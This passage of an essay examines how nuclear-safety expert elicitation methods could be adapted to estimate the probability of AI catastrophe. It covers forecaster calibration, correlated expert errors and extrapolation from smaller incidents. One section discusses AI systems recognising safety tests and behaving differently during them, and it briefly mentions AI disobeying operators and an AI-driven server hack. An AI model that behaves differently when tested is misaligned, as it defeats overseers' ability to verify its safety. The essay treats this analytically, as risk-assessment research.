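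Luck has a large effect on a score based on a few dozen questions, so a correlation near zero does not prove that skill is irrelevant. If luck accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would shrink to about 0.13. Still, an analyst would have had no reason to expect that weighting the participants by accuracy would raise or lower the estimate of the risk.

Later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating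 progress.

A reader commented that the problem set had only 15 problems, so the score of 33% means the model solved five. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 12% to 62%. The forecast of the record score was still too low, but the result is weak evidence of how much better the new model was.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

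Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Weighting experts by their accuracy on questions like these could therefore give the most influence to the people with the largest financial interest in AI.

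### Does skill at forecasting benchmarks carry over?

There is a reasonable case for judging experts on AI catastrophe partly by how well they have predicted AI progress. The first step in the four-step model is what AI systems will be able to do, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median expert thought a catastrophe much more likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Someone who has repeatedly expected too little progress has probably given the rapid scenario too little weight. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts let others track who is consistently right about AI progress. Without such a record, a panel has to judge its experts by reputation.

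Benchmark scores provide very little information about the remaining steps. An expert could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about whether an AI would disobey its operators or whether they could stop it. The median expert's estimate varied with the assumed pace of progress by a factor of about 12 for 2030 and 5 for 2100, but the concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 150. Much of that gap would probably remain even if the two groups agreed completely about capabilities.

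Forecasts by the language models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard support the same conclusion. When each model assumed that the best AI in six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, their combined estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of only 1.42.

Long time horizons are another difficulty. In a literature review cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, Luke Muehlhauser found no good evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. Expecting little change is often a good habit for questions about next year but may be a bad one for questions about 2035.

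It therefore seems sensible to use benchmark questions to weight experts on the first step only, and to find other questions for the rest. For the third step, the organisers could ask how many of 100 attempts by an outside team got past a company's safeguards, or how many hours the company took to notice an intrusion. Companies have these data but might not want to share them. For the last step, experts could estimate how quickly authorities contained particular disease outbreaks or cyberattacks. The analysts could then run Colson and Cooke's held-out test for each step and return to equal weights wherever performance weights failed it.

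### Interviews, integration and review

Interviewers could question AI experts as the NUREG-1150 interviewers questioned engineers, but they would need to test the wording first. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's organisers asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would say so or because they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

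Language models could help with this kind of check, but it is too early to use them as panelists. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Every step after the first in a sequence model requires an estimate of this kind.

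Integration would be harder. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). A few SSHAC workshops would probably not do much better.

An integrator could treat the two outlooks as branches of a logic tree. Suppose, for illustration, that the event has a probability of 0.01% on the sceptical branch and 5% on the concerned branch. With equal weights, the mean is about 2.5%. If the sceptical branch gets 90% of the weight, the mean is about 0.5%. Either weighting is defensible, so the report should show both branches and let readers apply their own weights.

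The integrator would also need each expert's own uncertainty range. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from individual experts' own uncertainty. If the same held for our event, an integrator who used only the spread of the experts' best estimates would report a standard deviation about 30% too small.

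The review could follow nuclear practice closely. The NRC requires reviewers to take part throughout a SSHAC study and to finish with a letter confirming that the team considered the relevant evidence without bias. It also wants enough documentation for others to reproduce the calculation. Such reviewers might have caught the 23% error before publication. The obstacle is that no AI regulator has the NRC's experience of judging such a study or its power to send one back.

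### No agreed list of ways to fail

Even with design drawings to work from, reactor analysts made incomplete lists of what could go wrong, but they stated what they had excluded. When the pipe-break panel left out earthquakes, the NRC commissioned a separate study of them.

An AI team would have much less to start from. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI scenarios tend to cover one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. The team could add a category for unlisted sequences and ask the experts how much of the risk it contains. If the listed sequences add up to 0.5% and the experts think those sequences cover between 20% and 80% of the risk, the estimated total is between about 0.6% and 2.5%.

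No calibration question could directly check that estimate of coverage, but each new incident provides a partial check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mentions a recent AI-driven hack of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reviewers could ask whether a list drawn up beforehand contained anything like it. If most incidents resembled nothing on the list, the experts should lower their estimate of its coverage.

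### A system that changes during the study

The first Swiss earthquake study took about four years. The rock under the plants stayed the same during the study, but an AI company might release several generations of models in four years. Nuclear studies also go out of date as plants age and new data arrive. The NRC calls a SSHAC study a snapshot in time and has a procedure for updating one. A small team repeats the analysis at Level 1 with the new evidence and compares the result with the old study. The owner then keeps the old study, revises the affected part, or replaces the whole study.

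An AI study could use the same procedure, with a fixed rule for when to start it, such as when a new model exceeds a certain score. Experts could also give probabilities for several levels of capability, as was done for the ransomware model. Faster progress would then change how much weight each answer gets without making the answers obsolete. They would still become outdated if companies changed how they trained or controlled their systems.

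A harder problem is that an AI may behave differently when it is being tested. Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing an AI model in a laboratory can provide certainty about what it will do elsewhere. Nuclear engineers faced a milder version of this problem when they used a scale model to predict how a real containment would fail. They corrected for differences in size and material, but did not have to account for the 

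structure recognising a test, as an AI might.

An AI system might recognise a safety test and behave differently during it, which would make a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that a system is unsafe, and safe systems always pass the test. If unsafe systems pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the system is unsafe to about 0.6%. If they can recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. An elicitation would therefore have to ask experts how often an unsafe system would pass, and they currently have little evidence on which to base an answer.

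### Experts with the same sources and employers

Nuclear specialists were a small group too, and some on the NUREG-1150 panels worked for the industry. The organisers recorded affiliations, tried to balance the panels and brought in outside reviewers, but these steps did not make the experts' errors independent.

Correlation between experts' errors can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging their estimates. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to fewer than two. A large survey of people who have all read the same papers can therefore produce a precise estimate that is wrong because they share a mistake.

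The large number of AI researchers would make it easier to replicate an elicitation. Hanks and colleagues wanted someone to repeat a SSHAC study with entirely different experts, which is hard in a field with a handful of leaders. AI Impacts sent its survey to nearly 20,000 addresses, so organisers could easily fill two panels at random and have each complete the whole procedure without contact with the other. If the results differed by a factor of ten, readers would know how much they depended on the choice of experts. Agreement would be less informative, since both panels would have read the same literature.

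### No equivalent of fracture mechanics

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters lack both of the usual grounds for a probability of AI extinction: comparable past events to count and a reliable theory to calculate from. They contrast this with asteroid impacts, whose probability can be estimated from past records and physics because the system is purely physical. In their view, past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

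The nuclear studies were in between. The pipe-break panel could build its base cases from operating records and fracture models, but the models depended heavily on their assumptions, so the base cases were weaker anchors than they may seem.

Smaller disasters are one possible anchor for estimates of AI catastrophe. Harford notes that analysts can observe smaller losses of money or life, which may be informative about larger ones, and the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard tracks several sizes of harm. Seismologists similarly extrapolate from small earthquakes, but they have long catalogues from which to work out how much rarer the large ones are.

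Suppose AI incidents that kill at least ten people happen once a year. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an incident ten times rarer, one that kills at least a million happens once in 100,000 years, and the chance of one in the next nine years is about 0.009%. If each tenfold increase makes it only three times rarer, such an incident happens once in 243 years and the chance is nearly 4%. Telling these two rates of decline apart would take many incidents of different sizes. The extrapolation would fail completely if loss of control were a new kind of event.

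Experiments could supply some of what is missing. Touzet and colleagues want researchers to establish how laboratory test results translate into real-world risk, which the ransomware panel had to guess. For example, a developer could use test results to predict how often its system will break a particular rule in ordinary use, then count how often it does. A regulator that shared Kotra and colleagues' worry about opinion replacing data would probably ask an AI company for these measurements before convening a panel.
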